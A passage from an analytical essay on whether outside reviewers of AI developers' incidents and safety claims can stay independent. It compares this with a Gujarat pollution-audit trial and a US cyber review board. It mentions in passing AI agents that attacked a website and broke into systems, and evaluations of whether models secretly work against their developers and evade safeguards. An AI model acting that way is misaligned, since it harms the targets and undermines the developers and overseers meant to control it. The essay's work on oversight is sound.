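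Payment creates a more obvious conflict. On September 18, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the developer with some of an employee's access. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but it said in the same announcement that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

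The two companies were already close partners. In December 2025 Anthropic had announced that Accenture would set up a business group built around Claude, train about 30,000 staff to use it, and give the coding tool Claude Code to tens of thousands of developers. Dario Amodei called this Anthropic's largest deployment yet. The companies also planned joint products for banks, hospitals and governments.

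By the September announcement, more than 100 researchers had signed an open letter on what makes an evaluator independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that evaluators should not belong to AI companies or answer to them, "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and should not accept payment that depends on their findings. On any ordinary reading, Accenture fails the condition on commercial business.

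Pooled funding would not remove this conflict of interest. Even if a government paid for every hour of evaluation, Accenture would still be selling services built on Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe would hurt its sales. Accenture is a very large company that does not depend on any one partner, and few organisations could hire evaluators on this scale. But Anthropic could have asked it to choose between selling Claude and evaluating it.

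A reviewer that refuses the developer's money can still face doubts about its independence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses the concern about money but not the one about personal ties, which are hard to avoid because so few people have the necessary skills.

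### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that choosing and paying reviewers changes what they report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required its most polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they chose and paid. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator.

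The rules already had some sensible safeguards. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

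Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put half of them under a new system with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
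- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- From the start of the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the same agencies repeated readings at a random sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare how honest the auditors were in the two groups.

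Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they looked plausible and were unlikely to attract the regulator's attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely, which lowered the rate to about 6%. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time and were more truthful under the new terms, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

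About six months after the last audit, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations. If readings follow a bell curve, the average plant under the new system would be cleaner than about 58% of plants under the old one. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, presumably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Outside the randomised comparison, they found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

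For AI incidents, the most useful finding from Gujarat is that the same auditors reported differently under different terms. They had qualifications, certificates and limits on repeat business, but these did little while the plant could hire someone else. Developers and reviewers often answer questions about independence by pointing to the reviewer's integrity. METR's integrity is not seriously in doubt, but the Gujarat finding is a good reason to care about the terms even when the reviewers are excellent.

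The repeated readings are harder to apply to incident review. A technician can go back to a chimney and measure the same pollutant, but nobody can measure again why an agent attacked a website. A second reviewer could still re-read a random fifth of the transcripts behind a report, or re-run some of the experiments, but the two reviewers might honestly disagree. Paying reviewers for accuracy would therefore be a mistake, because it would mostly reward them for agreeing with the second reviewer.

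Random assignment also worked partly because there were hundreds of plants and many auditors. AI has a handful of leading developers and not many more qualified reviewers, several of whom specialize. The state could also close a plant that refused an audit. Without that threat, a plant unhappy with its assigned auditor could have left the scheme, as an AI developer can now.

### Setting the scope

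OpenAI set the scope of the Hugging Face review so that it left out most questions about the company's own conduct. The scope of OpenAI's next round of reviews led to an open dispute.

On September 12, Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman's phrase was "employee-like access". Anthropic's announcement of the Accenture deal spells out what access comparable to an employee's would allow. Evaluators could watch models take shape in training, follow the decisions about how to build and release them, speak directly to employees, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. On November 16, OpenAI announced its four agreements:

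| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with access limited to agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | METR sets its own priorities, but within that one run |
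| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main function. Transluce said at the outset that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

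OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

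OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for judging its main safety claims. Starting with a pilot is reasonable, and no law required OpenAI to offer even that. But a pilot is not what Altman promised, and the lack of standards does not explain why assessors cannot read staff messages on Slack, as employees can.

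On December 4 the dispute extended to the terms of one of the agreements. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote publicly that OpenAI was not giving the access it had committed to and was limiting the assessment to part of one model's training. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said that assessors had access to the company's largest training run to date, including its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

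Both accounts could be accurate. Apollo's work has two stages, and its first report will cover only whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers. Apollo is supposed to assess the claim that training did not encourage such behavior. One very large run is a natural place to start, and it could refute that claim, but it could not establish it, because a model may have learned the behavior earlier. Two of the other claims concern internal use of the models and whether OpenAI could detect the behavior, and training records alone cannot settle those.

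Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Nightingale's researchers wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. An honest report like that would not be capture in the usual sense, but OpenAI could still say that outsiders had assessed its models. However, Apollo complained publicly about a company it depends on, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do.

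### Limiting which staff may speak

A reviewer can lose access to the most useful witnesses even when no rule prevents interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI put Altman back on its board after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the investigators. An employee with damaging information about a chief executive who had just regained his job would have needed courage to come forward.

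Early in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and gave no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

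Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said publicly that remaining staff might conclude that working closely with outside groups could cost them their jobs.

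OpenAI's research leaders gave a very different account in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, said they would remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and declined to give details.

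Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without the evidence, which OpenAI has kept private. Employers often have proper reasons for not discussing a dismissal, and sharing secrets with a trusted evaluator can still break a rule. The former employees also feared that OpenAI would use the episode as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened, and OpenAI signed METR as one of its four assessors in November.

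### Future access and the text

METR has been unusually open about the pressure that comes from wanting to work with companies again. In a footnote, it acknowledged that this pressure had influenced its editing of the Hugging Face report, including "judgment calls" about redaction, and explained that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. It still stood by its conclusions.

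The footnote describes two pressures. METR has an interest in its own future access, a conflict any repeat supplier has. It also believes that the public benefits when companies invite investigators, so a harsh report could do harm by discouraging the next company from inviting one. The second pressure is harder to resist because the motive is respectable, and it would affect even a reviewer with no interest in its own survival.

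METR's assurance about its conclusions is credible. But readers cannot see which judgment calls METR means, and tone and emphasis affect how seriously a regulator or a journalist takes a finding. METR could have dealt with this by listing the changes it made after OpenAI's comments, as it did for its review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report.

The developer has the most control over the text when it writes it. For years, outside testers' results mostly reached the public through system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it reports testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Under that standard, a company can leave out a finding without changing the tester's own report. The separate reports that METR and Apollo now publish are an improvement, even with redactions.

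### A board that did not need an invitation

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major computer security failures, had little formal power but did not depend on money or future work from the companies it reviewed. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in February 2022. Its members came from government and industry, and the first group included people from Google and Microsoft. The board could not compel anyone to hand over evidence, and Congress did not grant the subpoena power DHS requested for it in 2023.

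In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The board's report, published in April 2024, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, and the board criticised it for leaving an inaccurate explanation on its website for months. The board's deputy chair, a Google executive, stood aside from this review. Microsoft cooperated, and its president, Brad Smith, later told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

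A reviewer without legal powers can therefore be severe, at least in favourable conditions. The US government was both a victim and a major customer, so refusing to cooperate would have been expensive for Microsoft. The State Department had its own logs and had detected the intrusion itself, and Microsoft had no contract allowing it to edit the result. An AI developer whose agents broke into a government system might face similar pressure, but one whose agents attacked a small foreign company probably would not.

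The board had weaknesses too. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had exploited weaknesses in software from several companies, including Microsoft. It examined a different flaw instead, and ProPublica later reported that this had left Microsoft's part in the hack largely unexamined. Even a public reviewer that is independent of the company under review depends on the government. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of all DHS advisory committees, including this board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

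### What the remedies would cost

Most remedies for capture make volunteering for review less attractive, and a developer that expects a hostile process may not invite anyone. METR's footnote shows that reviewers take this risk seriously. The risk is probably smaller after a public scandal. OpenAI was under heavy pressure when it invited METR in July, and its November agreements followed a pledge to the White House. The risk is greatest for incidents that nobody outside the company knows about. Anthropic found three of its break-ins by searching its own records and then disclosed them. A company might search less thoroughly if it expected disclosure to bring a reviewer it could not choose, on terms it could not negotiate.

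In Gujarat, having a third party assign the auditors kept plants from choosing lenient ones. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) describes a similar proposal for AI, in which independent reviewers would handle researchers' requests for access, partly so that companies would not select their own evaluators. One drawback is a worse match between reviewer and problem, since someone who is good at reading transcripts may know little about weapons or network security. The developer also has to trust a reviewer it did not choose with its secrets. Letting the developer reject one or two candidates, with written reasons, would reduce both problems and still leave it much less choice than it has now.

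Developers could pay into a common fund that neither they nor the reviewers control, much as listed companies finance the US audit inspectors. The fund would have to be large. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least $400 million a year on average. At that rate, the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months would last about nine weeks. A voluntary fund would give its largest contributors influence, because they could threaten to leave. A compulsory levy would avoid that but would need a law. Small developers would also pay for reviews of incidents at large ones unless the levy rose with revenue or computing power.

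**Fixed publication rights.** If every reviewer had the same right to publish its conclusions and explain the redactions, none would have to negotiate for that right while hoping to be invited back. The developer's obvious response is to show reviewers less evidence, because it keeps control of whatever it withholds. The right to publish therefore needs to come with a right to see the record, or reviewers may have little evidence to report on.

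The argument between Meinke and Chen would be much easier to judge if each request for access had a date, a short description and an answer. A public register of refusals would put some pressure on developers at almost no expense. Reviewers could abuse it by making extravagant requests, and an entry such as "training data for model X" might reveal that model X exists. Using broad categories, delaying entries by a month and leaving space for the developer's reasons would deal with most of these problems. More than 400 scientists have called for an international body with a registry of serious security incidents, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*. That body could also keep the register of refusals.

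**Inspection of reviewers.** Someone who read METR's working papers could test Sacks's suspicions by checking, for example, whether METR demanded less evidence from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Few people could do this well, and many of them work for rival evaluators or used to work with the people they would inspect. Inspections would also let more people learn each developer's secrets. Inspecting two or three randomly chosen reports a year might be enough to keep reviewers careful.

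**Legal compulsion.** A law requiring developers to accept outside review would remove the worry that they will stop volunteering for it. The FRONTIER Act would have experts outside the companies judge whether their safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. One argument for the bill, made in Fortune (2026), is that it would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. That larger pool of reviewers would make every other remedy easier. But unless someone other than the companies assigns and pays the reviewers, they could compete to please the companies that hire them, as happened in Gujarat before the trial.

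Legal compulsion may also make a company less forthcoming. In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI gave METR more transcripts than it had to, but a company under a legal order might supply only what the order listed. The law could set a minimum, such as access to every transcript connected with an incident, and still allow more generous arrangements. It should also protect the reviewing body from sudden dismissal, for example with fixed terms for its members and several years of funding in advance.
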